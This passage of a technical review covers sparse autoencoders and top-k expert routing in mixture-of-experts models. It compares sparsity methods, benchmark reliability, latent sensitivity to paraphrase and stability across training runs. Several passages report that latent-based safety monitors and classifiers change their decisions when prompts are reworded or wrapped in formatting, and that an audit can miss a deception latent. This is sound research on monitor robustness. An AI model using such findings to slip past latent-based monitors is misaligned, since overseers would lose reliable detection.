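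None of this explains why top-k beat BatchTopK under the same settings. BatchTopK can keep 20 latents on every input if that works best, so it should be able to reconstruct about as well as top-k, and on language models it usually does slightly better. Here it explained 10 percentage points less variance at k = 20, which suggests that its training got stuck in a poor solution. If so, the result shows that plain top-k has the advantage of being easier to train on this kind of data, but not that letting the number of latents vary between inputs is inherently worse. Training plain top-k with 4,096 latents at L0 values from 15 to 45, and scoring it in both ways, would show how general the advantage is.

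Korznikov and colleagues themselves call top-k's advantage an artifact of the simplified data, because partly random versions of top-k scored nearly as well on Gemma as fully trained ones. But measures that can hardly distinguish random latents from trained ones can't show that top-k loses its advantage on Gemma.

### Random baselines

Those partly random versions are the main subject of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. If a measure shows that an SAE has learned real features, a fully trained SAE should clearly beat one whose directions are random. Korznikov and colleagues tested three baselines. One has random decoder directions that never change. Another has random encoder weights that never change. In the third, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma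 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

An SAE with a decoder close to its random initialization scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, almost as high as the fully trained SAE's 0.90. The results for JumpReLU were similar, so this problem affects both fixed budgets and penalties.

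Despite their names, the baselines are only partly random. A latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that direction, enough to carry a lot of information. The random decoder had a trained encoder, and Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. The fully trained SAEs also led by a statistically significant margin on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on single-latent probing in 21 and on RAVEL in 20.

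Karvonen and colleagues tried a different baseline, training SAEs on a version of Pythia 1B with random weights. On most measures, these scored much lower than SAEs trained on the real model, so the measures detect some structure that language models learn. But a fully random decoder lowered the single-latent probing score by only 0.03, so a difference of 0.02 between two sparsity methods is very weak evidence of which one found better features.

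### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

Bal's July 2026 audit, which also supplied the toy-network test of shrinkage, raises another problem with scores based on cosines. The network represents 22 of its 32 features well. At an L0 of about 4, the top-k SAE matched all 22, while the L1 SAE matched 77% of them. With about 9 active latents in the top-k SAE and 11 in the L1 SAE, each matched only 23%, although top-k still reconstructed much better. On average, only about 1.1 of the 22 features are present on an input, so all these SAEs had more active latents than they needed.

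A close match means that a latent's decoder direction is right, but the latent may still not activate when its feature is present. Bal tested this for two top-k SAEs, with k = 4 and k = 13. Each test input contained a single feature. Bal switched off the matching latent and compared the change in the network's output for that feature with the changes for all other features. In a second test, Bal switched the latent on for inputs without the feature.

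With k = 4, switching off a latent typically affected the right output more than 100 times as much as the others. But 2 of the 22 matching latents never activated for their features, although the cosines were above 0.999. In both cases, two features shared a direction with opposite signs, like the pair sharing one number in the first section. The SAE learned one latent for both, and since activations can't be negative, the latent responded to only one of them. Bal's score ignores the sign of the cosine, so it counted both features as found. Bal could still steer with the latent by applying it with a negative sign.

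It is misleading for Bal's abstract to emphasize that up to 77% of recovered features had latents that never activated. That figure comes from a first run with k = 13, in which 17 of the 22 best matches never activated. Only one of those 17 had a cosine above 0.90, the threshold for counting a feature as recovered. In a second run, after changes meant only to make the computation repeatable, 18 features passed the threshold and 3 of their latents never activated. The SAE with k = 13 had previously found only about 11% of the features, so its results vary a lot between runs.

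Bal ran no causal tests on L1 SAEs, so these tests don't show which method is better. An L1 SAE's activations can't be negative either, so its 77% match rate may also include latents that never respond to their features. Bal also tried the test on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Of 83 concepts, 7 had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those 7 latents never activated. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate for real models.

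### Can the benchmarks tell good SAEs from bad ones?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six SAEBench evaluations by scoring the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, tracking scores during training, and testing whether SAEs with better scores on artificial data matched the true features better.

Two of the measures on which Matryoshka scored best did poorly as measures of SAE quality. Targeted probe perturbation had almost no correlation with the true quality of the SAEs when it switched off 10 latents, and its scores fell during training when it switched off 50 or more. Spurious correlation removal gave an SAE built from the true features a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents switched off, better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

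Matryoshka's remaining evidence is its results on RAVEL, absorption and sparse probing. The audit didn't cover absorption, which measures one specific fault, and it couldn't test RAVEL on artificial data because RAVEL needs a real language model. Matryoshka's high scores on SynthSAEBench give it some independent support, but Korznikov and colleagues' results on the same data count against it. The nested loss appears to reduce absorption, as it should in theory, but whether it improves features more generally is less certain.

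Even the better measures are too imprecise for many comparisons. For two SAEs scored once each, single-latent probing can reliably detect only differences of at least 0.035. All the differences in that measure between Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs were smaller. A newer version of the probing test, with 113 datasets instead of 5, can detect a difference of 0.004. RAVEL's main score is equally precise. But these thresholds account only for noise in the scoring. When Chanin trained each of four similar Matryoshka SAEs three times, on several measures a different SAE scored best with each training seed.

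### Which methods do released SAEs use?

Researchers continue to release SAEs of both kinds. The SAE that Chanin scored repeatedly uses JumpReLU and comes from Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. The 2025 SAEBench collection contains more than 200 SAEs and covers all seven types, so anyone can compare budgets and penalties on the same activations. The SAEs that Chanin trained and released with his 2026 audit all use BatchTopK, and most also use Matryoshka training.

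## Do the same features appear again when the wording or the training run changes?

Suppose a safety team finds a latent that activates on requests for help with a crime, and sets an alarm on it. The alarm works only if the latent also activates when someone rewords the request. Explanations and audits depend on this too. If a latent seems to explain why a model refused one request, but stays off for a rewording that the model also refuses, the explanation covers only the first wording.

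Analysts who treat a latent as a discovery about the model also need to check that it appears again in a new training run. If a second SAE, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, has no similar latent, the original latent may reflect the training run more than the model.

### Sensitivity to similar texts

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. This shows what the latent responds to, but not how often it fails to respond. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a latent and asked it for ten similar texts. They defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated it. Human raters judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its original examples, compared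 with 83% for genuine examples. Most failures therefore come from the latent and not from badly written texts.

Most latents had high sensitivity in a JumpReLU SAE with a million latents trained on Gemma 2 2B. But of 1,347 latents that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Average sensitivity rose slightly with L0 when dictionary size was fixed.

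Tian and colleagues also compared the seven SAE types in SAEBench. L1 SAEs had the lowest sensitivity on Gemma and were among the lowest on Pythia, which fits their high absorption. The measurements were too noisy to rank the other six types.

### Larger budgets and rare latents

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, apply a narrower test to top-k SAEs. GPT-4o paraphrased short texts, and people checked that the meaning had survived. If $A_i(x)$ is 1 when latent $i$ is active on text $x$ and 0 otherwise, its sensitivity to paraphrase is

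$$S_i = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,A_i(x)=1}\; P\big(A_i(x') = 1\big),$$

where $x'$ is a random paraphrase of $x$. In words, it is the chance that a latent active on the original is still active on the paraphrase.

They trained SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k, using three random seeds for each. Among rare latents, which they define as active on 0.5% to 5% of activation vectors, average sensitivity changed as follows:

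| Number of latents | Sensitivity | k | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.575 | 32 | 0.645 |
| 6,144 | 0.589 | 64 | 0.591 |
| 12,288 | 0.570 | 128 | 0.497 |

Dictionary size had little effect, but raising k from 32 to 128 caused a drop of almost 15 percentage points. Over the same range, the reconstruction error of the largest SAEs fell from 1.35 to 0.89. Choosing k by reconstruction error alone would therefore select the SAE whose rare latents were least reliable.

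This may be because a budget of 128 also admits latents ranked 33rd to 128th, whose weaker activations are easier to lose. The strongest 32 latents might be just as reliable as with a smaller budget, or more so, because the cutoff is further below them. Comparing the strongest 32 latents in both kinds of SAE would help settle this, but Huang and colleagues don't report doing so.

The same distinction may explain why Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend with L0. Their new texts mostly imitate the passages that activate each latent most strongly, whereas the paraphrase test counts all activations, including weak ones. A higher L0 could make latents respond more reliably to clear examples of their concept while also adding many weak activations that disappear when the text is reworded.

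The absolute values are less reliable than the trend. For each text, Huang and colleagues averaged the activation vectors of up to 64 tokens and passed the average through an SAE trained on single tokens, which can give very different results from ordinary use. In one check, rare latents that were active on a text were also active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text 45% of the time, although each is active on at most 5% of ordinary activation vectors. The paper also gives two sensitivities, 0.585 and 0.454, for what appear to be the same five SAEs with k = 128, a gap nearly as large as the effect of k.

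The averages exclude latents that activate on less than 0.5% of vectors, which make up about 8,800 of the roughly 11,900 living latents in the largest SAEs. Tian and colleagues used a much lower cutoff of 15 activating examples in two million tokens.

### The margin above the cutoff

A top-k latent can switch off in two ways. Suppose k = 3 and the four highest scores on a text, before selection, are 5, 2, 0.3 and 0.2. If a paraphrase changes the last two to 0.25 and 0.3, the third latent switches off because the fourth now scores higher, although the third's own score has barely changed. If the paraphrase instead changes them to −0.1 and −0.4, the third latent stays in the top three, but the ReLU sets it to zero. Only the first kind of loss is specific to a fixed budget, because any rule with a threshold of zero or more would also switch the latent off in the second case.

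For the first kind, the important quantity is the active margin, the latent's score minus the highest rejected score. If a paraphrase changes the margin $m$ by an amount $\eta$, the latent is no longer selected when $\eta < -m$. Latents with small margins should therefore drop out most often. Huang and colleagues sorted the selected latents into eight equal groups by margin. After paraphrasing, 94.1% of the latents in the lowest group left the top 128. This share fell steadily as the margin rose, to 0.6% in the highest group.

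These groups contain 37,756 cases, almost exactly 128 for each of 295 text pairs. They therefore seem to include every selected latent, even those with scores of zero or less, which were never active. The margin looks less predictive on a separate measure. A latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed in 73% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. In six other layers of GPT-2, the figure was between 75% and 85%. The eight groups would imply about 90%, so the two results probably use different sets of latents.

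Huang and colleagues distinguish latents that are outranked from those that the ReLU zeroes, but they don't count how many are lost in each way. They report only, in an appendix, that "a substantial share" of the latents that left the top k had a score of zero or less on the original text. Gao and colleagues noted that in ordinary top-k training, the k largest values are almost always positive. The difference may come from the averaged vectors, in which case the balance between the two kinds of loss would be different on single tokens.

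### Training latents to keep their rank

The margin suggests a remedy, which Huang and colleagues call pairwise rank stabilization. During training, the SAE also processes pairs of a text $x$ and its paraphrase $x'$. Let $a_i(x')$ be the score of latent $i$ on the paraphrase, and let $B(x')$ be a soft average of the eight scores just below the cutoff there. The extra loss is

$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{i\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big[\max\big(0,\ \gamma - a_i(x') + B(x')\big)\Big],$$

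with $\gamma = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.004$. If the competitors average 0.50 and a latent that was active on the original scores 0.30 on the paraphrase, it adds 0.21 to the average inside the brackets. At 0.51 or above it adds nothing, so the loss only asks latents to stay slightly ahead of their closest competitors.

| Model and texts | Sensitivity of rare latents, ordinary training | With the ranking loss |
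|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, texts used to choose the settings | 0.585 | 0.707 |
| GPT-2, held-out texts | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.929 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.647 | 0.639 |

On 856 held-out texts, the loss added 8.8 percentage points, while the reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888 and the share of living latents stayed at 97%. A cruder remedy, widening the gap at the cutoff on every input, lowered sensitivity to 0.428 and roughly quadrupled the reconstruction error.

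The loss produced a small gain on Qwen and none on Gemma. Huang and colleagues suggest that it helps only where many scores lie close to the cutoff. The scores on either side of the cutoff were less than 0.01 apart on 19% of texts for Gemma and 54% for GPT-2. But Qwen had the highest share, at 74%, and its rare latents were already the most reliable of the three. The closeness of scores at the cutoff is therefore a poor predictor of how reliable a model's latents are.

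Even the gain on GPT-2 may have little to do with meaning. In a further check, the ranking loss raised the share of rare latents that stayed active on a true paraphrase from 69.0% to 75.5%, but it also raised the share that stayed active on a paraphrase of a different text from 45.2% to 50.7%. Most of the improvement could therefore come from latents becoming more active in general.

### Thresholds have a boundary too

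These results don't show that penalties do better, because Huang and colleagues didn't train penalty-based and top-k SAEs on the same activations. They also examined one public JumpReLU SAE, trained on Gemma 2 9B, and found the same pattern. Among the tenth of active latents closest to their thresholds, 61.8% switched off after paraphrasing, compared with 1.5% of the tenth furthest above them. Overall, about 24% switched off, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the GPT-2 results because the model, the dictionary and the number of active latents all differ.

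In theory, a top-k latent can switch off because other latents' scores rise, while a JumpReLU latent switches off only if its own score falls below its threshold. If all scores fall by the same proportion, the top-k selection stays the same, but some JumpReLU latents can switch off. Which rule is more reliable therefore depends on whether rewording mostly changes the order of the scores or their overall strength, and no study has measured this.

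### Whole sets of active latents

Some analysts compare whole sets of active latents instead of following one latent at a time. This makes sense if the set works like a list of properties. Changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should then add latents without removing those for the shovel.

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 sequences of phrases by putting one to five adjectives in front of a noun, and recorded which latents were active on the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents active on the bare noun. This share grew with the number of adjectives and tended to be larger in later layers.

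A fixed budget causes some of these losses. With k = 32, if eight new latents become active on a token, eight old ones must drop out, a quarter of the set. But Bolik and colleagues found losses of similar size in top-k SAEs on GPT-2, JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, and ReLU SAEs on Mistral 7B. JumpReLU and ReLU SAEs have no fixed budget, so the budget can't be the main cause everywhere. Each activation rule was tested on different language models, so the comparison could still hide a moderate difference between rules. It didn't include BatchTopK or Gated SAEs.

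The Gemma SAEs, which use Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, lost about as many latents as the others. This is evidence against another possible explanation, absorption, in which a "yellow shovel" latent takes over from the "shovel" latent. Interference between overlapping directions may contribute. When Bolik and colleagues added random combinations of decoder directions to Gemma's activations, some layers lost a similar share of latents, but the losses didn't grow in later layers as they did with real adjectives.

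Some latents may also be right to switch off. The noun comes right after "a" in "This is a shovel" but not in "This is a yellow shovel", so a latent for words that come right after "a" should switch off. This would fit the finding that the first adjective usually removes more latents than any later one. The measure also counts a barely active latent as much as a strongly active one, so losing half of the latents doesn't necessarily mean losing half of the information.

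A monitor that combines hundreds of latents can still depend on a few that respond to formatting. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) altered 1,000 prompts without changing the request and recorded how the latents of 27 published SAEs responded. In all 27, irrelevant context or a formatting wrapper caused larger recurring changes than small edits to punctuation or words. They then trained one linear safety classifier on the latents of Gemma 3 4B and another on those of Llama 3.1 8B. The altered prompts changed 4.2% to 9.5% of the classifiers' decisions, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. The classifiers used 415 and 862 latents, but resetting about 20 to their values on the original prompt reversed 72% of the errors.

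### Training again from different random weights

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. The SAEs all had 16,384 latents, k = 64 and the same training data in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. A latent counts as reappearing in another SAE if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some decoder direction in that SAE. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

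They also measured stability under other activation rules, on the same layer and with the same dictionary size:

| Method | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| Top-k | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
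| Top-k | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |

Penalties produce clearly more stable latents than fixed budgets do. At an explained variance of 0.902, top-k has three times as many unstable latents as JumpReLU. Gerasimov and colleagues describe L1's stability as a trade-off against its weaker reconstruction, but this doesn't fully account for the difference. L1 with 91 active latents explains almost as much variance as top-k with 32, and its latents are still much more stable. Top-k and BatchTopK are nearly identical in stability, so it makes little difference whether the budget applies to each token or to the batch.

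Reproducible latents can still be wrong. An L1 penalty shrinks activations in every run, and absorption could also recur. Within top-k, a smaller k gives more stable latents, but there is evidence that researchers already set L0 too low, and an SAE with too few active latents could mix features in the same way each time. A cosine of 0.7 is also a lenient standard for a match, because two directions that meet it can each have about half of their squared length perpendicular to the other.

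Features look much less reproducible when latents are matched by when they activate. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts two latents as matching if both are active on at least a tenth of the inputs that activate either one. Two latents that each activate on 100 inputs would need to share only 19 of them. Even with this low threshold, 68% of the latents in one SAE had no match in a second SAE trained from a different seed. The paper notes that rarely active latents inflate this figure because they have few chances to activate together.

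Longer training doesn't remove the instability. In the main top-k setting, the share of unstable latents levelled off near 8% after 10 billion tokens. This share varies widely between models. With 16,384 latents, it was between 0.5% and 4.2% in three layers of Gemma 2 2B, but 22% in layer 4 of GPT-2. With 65,536 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, it reached 47%.

### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

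Unstable latents mostly respond to spelling and other surface details. Among latents with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to the phrase "so as to". Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents degraded the SAE's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency.

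Taken together, though, the unstable latents of one SAE span much the same part of the activation space as those of another, so they are not just noise. For example, if a model represents many spelling patterns as directions within a single plane, two SAEs can both cover the plane but divide it along different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a shared plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run.

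The real subspaces are much less compact than that plane. Unstable latents occupy about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents, as measured by effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of directions uses. The mechanism is plausible, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain every unstable latent.

Checking whether latents reappear can also reveal a failure that automatic descriptions miss. On a version of GPT-2 with random weights, many latents still got descriptions that predicted their activations well, but hardly any of the latents were stable.

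### Claims about single latents

Rewording and retraining matter for different claims. A monitor runs on one fixed SAE, so its designers need a latent to activate on new wordings, which they can test directly with paraphrases and added context. They don't need the same latent to exist in another SAE. Retraining matters more than rewording to someone who argues that a model represents a particular concept as a direction. They should train several SAEs and check that a similar latent appears in most of them, because reading more examples from one SAE can't establish this.

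In both cases, a strong activation is better evidence than a missing one. Latents far above the cutoff rarely switch off after a paraphrase, but a competitor, a threshold or an extra adjective can keep a latent off even when the concept is present. An audit can therefore find no active "deception" latent even though the model is representing deception. An activation near the cutoff is also poor evidence that two texts differ in meaning.

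Using larger units can make results more consistent but less specific. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied circuits, the sets of a model's parts responsible for a behaviour. The neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. But disabling the larger parts found for one task harmed other tasks about as much as it harmed that one.

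Analysts who want to keep working with single latents can combine several training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of independently trained SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often, and briefly trained a new SAE built from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. It scored slightly higher on automated interpretability and single-latent probing, and slightly lower on two other SAEBench measures. The method requires several full training runs, and the final training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible.

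## How does a fixed budget work in mixture-of-experts routing?

A mixture-of-experts router picks k experts for each token much as a top-k SAE picks latents, and Ayonrinde treats the two as direct counterparts. A strict budget is more attractive here than in SAEs because the layer is sparse to save computation, not to be readable. The experts should also all get about equal work, a requirement that SAEs don't have.

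### From router scores to the layer's output

Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives the standard formulas for the layer. The score of expert $i$ is $s_i = r_i \cdot x$, where $x$ is the token's activation vector and $r_i$ is a vector that the router learns for that expert. The router turns the scores of the selected set $T$, the top k, into weights that add up to 1, and the layer adds the weighted outputs to $x$:

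$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = x + \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Suppose four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k = 2. A softmax over all four would give them 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The layer drops the last two and rescales the others to 73% and 27%.

Because of the rescaling, the weights depend only on how the selected experts' scores compare with each other. Scores of −1 and −2 would also give 73% and 27%. In an SAE, a latent that matches the input poorly has a small activation, but here the selected experts' weights add up to 100% even for a token that suits none of the experts.

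### Fixed compute, uneven load

A mixture-of-experts layer saves computation by not running the experts it doesn't select, whereas a top-k SAE saves little because it still has to compute a value for every latent. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion for each token. With a fixed k, every token also requires the same amount of computation, so engineers can plan memory and running time in advance.

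The budget fixes the work per token but not the work per expert. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used chips that need to know the size of every computation beforehand, so they gave each expert a fixed capacity:

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{tokens in the batch}}{\text{number of experts}} \times \text{capacity factor}.$$

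With 8,000 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert can process up to 1,250 tokens. If 2,000 tokens are routed to the same expert, 750 of them skip it and continue to the next layer unchanged. A higher capacity factor reduces the number of these dropped tokens but wastes memory and computation on unused slots. In the Switch Transformers experiments, typically less than 1% of tokens were dropped.

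### From noisy gating to a single expert

*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the modern sparse layer, placing it between two layers of an LSTM, an older kind of language model. The layer's router adds random noise to each expert's score before selecting the top k, and it learns how much noise to add. The noise makes an expert's chance of selection vary smoothly with its score instead of jumping from 0 to 1. If an expert's score is 0.5 below the score it has to beat and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the expert has a 31% chance of selection. Adding up these chances over a batch gives a smooth estimate of each expert's load, which training can use to even out the loads. The random gates for L0 penalties also use noise to make an all-or-nothing choice smooth.

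Models with four active experts had a test perplexity of 45.0 when those four were the only experts, and 34.1 when the router chose them from 4,096. The amount of computation was about the same.

Shazeer and colleagues conjectured that a router needs at least two active experts to learn. This is true when the selected experts' weights are rescaled to sum to 1, because a single selected expert then always has a weight of 1, whatever its score. The Switch Transformer can use one expert because it skips the rescaling. An expert selected with a probability of 64% contributes 0.64 times its output, so the gradient can still raise or lower its score. With 128 experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, the Switch Transformer reached Fedus and colleagues' target quality in 65 hours, compared with 81 hours for a model with two active experts.

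### How a few experts take over

Without a countermeasure, the router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. Shazeer and colleagues describe this imbalance as self-reinforcing, because the favoured experts get more training and improve, so the router selects them even more. The others receive no tokens and therefore no gradient. Dead latents arise in top-k SAEs in much the same way. Unlike an overused latent, which requires no extra computation, an overused expert slows down the whole system.

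In one experiment, a model had 256 experts, with four active per token. Without any balancing, the busiest expert processed about 28% of all tokens, 17.8 times the average load. The model's test perplexity was 39.8, compared with 35.6 for a balanced model.

A balanced model with only 32 experts scored 39.7, so the collapse removed nearly all the benefit of having eight times as many. This is consistent with the loads, which were as uneven as if about 25 experts had shared all the tokens equally and the other 231 had received none. In *MoRE*, Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) attribute the loss to overloaded experts receiving more facts than they can store while the parameters of underused experts sit idle.

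### A price on popular experts

The usual countermeasure is a load-balancing loss. In the Switch Transformer's version, which has one active expert per token, each layer adds

$$\alpha\, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\, P_i$$

to the training loss. Here $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives that expert. With eight experts, the loss takes these values:

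| How the router uses the experts | Sum of $f_i P_i$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly: each has 1/8 of the tokens and the probability | 0.125 | α |
| One has 30% of both, the others 10% each | 0.16 | 1.28α |
| One gets every token, with an average probability of 20% | 0.2 | 1.6α |
| One gets every token, with a probability of 100% | 1 | 8α |

The loss can be low even when the selection has collapsed completely, as in the third row, but its gradient still pushes the router towards balance. The share $f_i$ is a count and has no useful gradient, so training acts on $P_i$. The slope of the loss with respect to $P_i$ is $8\alpha f_i$, which is proportional to the expert's current load. In the third row, the slope is $8\alpha$ for the favoured expert and zero for the others, so training shifts probability away from the favoured expert. Since the router only slightly prefers that expert, a small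 shift is enough to redirect many tokens.

The layer therefore combines a budget with a penalty. The penalty affects how often each expert is active across many inputs. The L1 and L0 penalties in SAEs affect how many units are active on each input, but here k already fixes that number.

The penalty can also push tokens away from the experts that suit them best. Suppose half of a batch is computer code, and one of the eight experts is much better at code than the others. If each token goes to one expert and all experts are used equally, the code expert can take only an eighth of the batch, so three quarters of the code has to go to other experts. If the load must be even within every document, a document that is all code has to use all eight experts equally. Li reports that Qwen3, a family of models from Alibaba, avoids this by balancing the load over the global batch. *DeepSeekMoE* (2024)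 notes that overly strict balancing harms performance, and applies only a small penalty to individual experts and a larger one to groups of experts that share a device.

How much the penalty reduces model quality depends on the setup. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that a large α clearly degraded the model, while a small one left the load uneven. But in the 2017 experiments, which used different balancing losses, raising both coefficients from 0.01 to 1 left the perplexity at 35.7. Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.00001 to 0.1 and settled on 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without interfering with training.

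### Letting experts choose their tokens

Expert-choice routing reverses the selection, so each expert picks the tokens that score highest for it. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) works out how many tokens each expert takes. With 1,000 tokens, eight experts and an average of two experts per token, each expert takes exactly 250. The load is even without any penalty, and no expert overflows. However, *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) points out that several experts often pick the same token while other tokens go unpicked.

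The method has a serious flaw in models that generate text from left to right. During training, a later token can outscore an earlier one and take its place with an expert. Whether an expert processed the earlier token then carries information about what comes next, which the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculate that nine layers with 16 experts each, two of them active on average, could leak about 50 bits per token, while identifying one token in their vocabulary of 32,000 takes only 15. When the model is in use, the later tokens don't exist yet, so it can't rely on this information.

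*Slicing and Dicing* (2026) gives two reasons for letting tokens choose experts instead. Expert choice causes the leak, and it also gives some tokens more computation than others and effectively drops some altogether. The leak is much less of a problem for diffusion language models because they don't write strictly from left to right.

### Balancing by adjusted biases

Wang and colleagues, most of them at DeepSeek, balance the load without a penalty. They add a bias $b_i$ to each expert's score when selecting the top k experts, but not when weighting the experts' outputs. After each batch, they lower an expert's bias by 0.001 if its load was above average and raise it by 0.001 if its load was below average.

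Suppose k = 1 and a token's scores are 0.62 for an overloaded expert and 0.60 for an underused one. The biases close the gap by 0.002 per batch, so after 11 batches the token goes to the underused expert, whose weight is still 0.60. This resembles the controller that steers an SAE's L0 towards a target. Because the biases depend only on earlier batches, they contain no information about later tokens.

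The biases still send some tokens to experts with lower scores, but they avoid a gradient that changes the router's weights for reasons unrelated to predicting text. The method cut the busiest expert's load from 72% above average to 4% in a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 52% to 4% in one with 3 billion. Perplexity improved only from 9.56 to 9.50 in the smaller model and from 7.97 to 7.92 in the larger one.

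Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, repeated the comparison with 64 experts, six of them active, and added a router trained without gradient descent. This router keeps a running average of the activation vectors each expert has processed, and sends each new token to the experts whose averages are most similar to the token's own vector.

| Balancing method | Training perplexity | Busiest expert's excess load |
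|---|---|---|
| Load-balancing loss | 15.09 | 53% |
| Biases | 15.01 | 8% |
| Biases and a loss within each sequence | 15.03 | 10% |
| Running averages and biases | 15.40 | 4% |

In both comparisons, the biases greatly improve balance and improve quality by about half a percent. The main benefit is therefore in efficiency.

### What recent open models use

In the best-known open models of 2025 and 2026, the router sends each token to a fixed number of experts. Wong and colleagues list the configurations of models up to 2025, and the *DeepSeek-V4* report adds two from 2026. The counts leave out shared experts, which process every token.

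| Model | Year | Experts per layer | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 | 128 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 2025 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2025 | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 2025 | 512 | 10 | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | 256 | 6 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 384 | 6 | 1.6% |

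Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from 2024, had only eight experts and used two at a time. As the number of experts grows, scoring them takes more computation, because the router scores every expert, including those it doesn't select. Wong and colleagues reduce this computation by first compressing the activation vector to a few dozen numbers.

The DeepSeek models balance the load across experts mainly with biases. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) adds a loss that penalizes extreme imbalance within a single sequence, and states that the load stayed even enough that the model dropped no tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* keeps both the biases and the loss, but gives the loss a weight of only 0.0001. In the first three layers of the V4 models, a fixed hash function picks the experts based only on the token's identity, so the selection in those layers is not learned.

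### How stable is the routing?

Rounding errors alone can make a router unstable. When Fedus and colleagues trained a model with 32 experts entirely in a low-precision number format, training diverged. Computing only the router in higher precision fixed this without slowing training.

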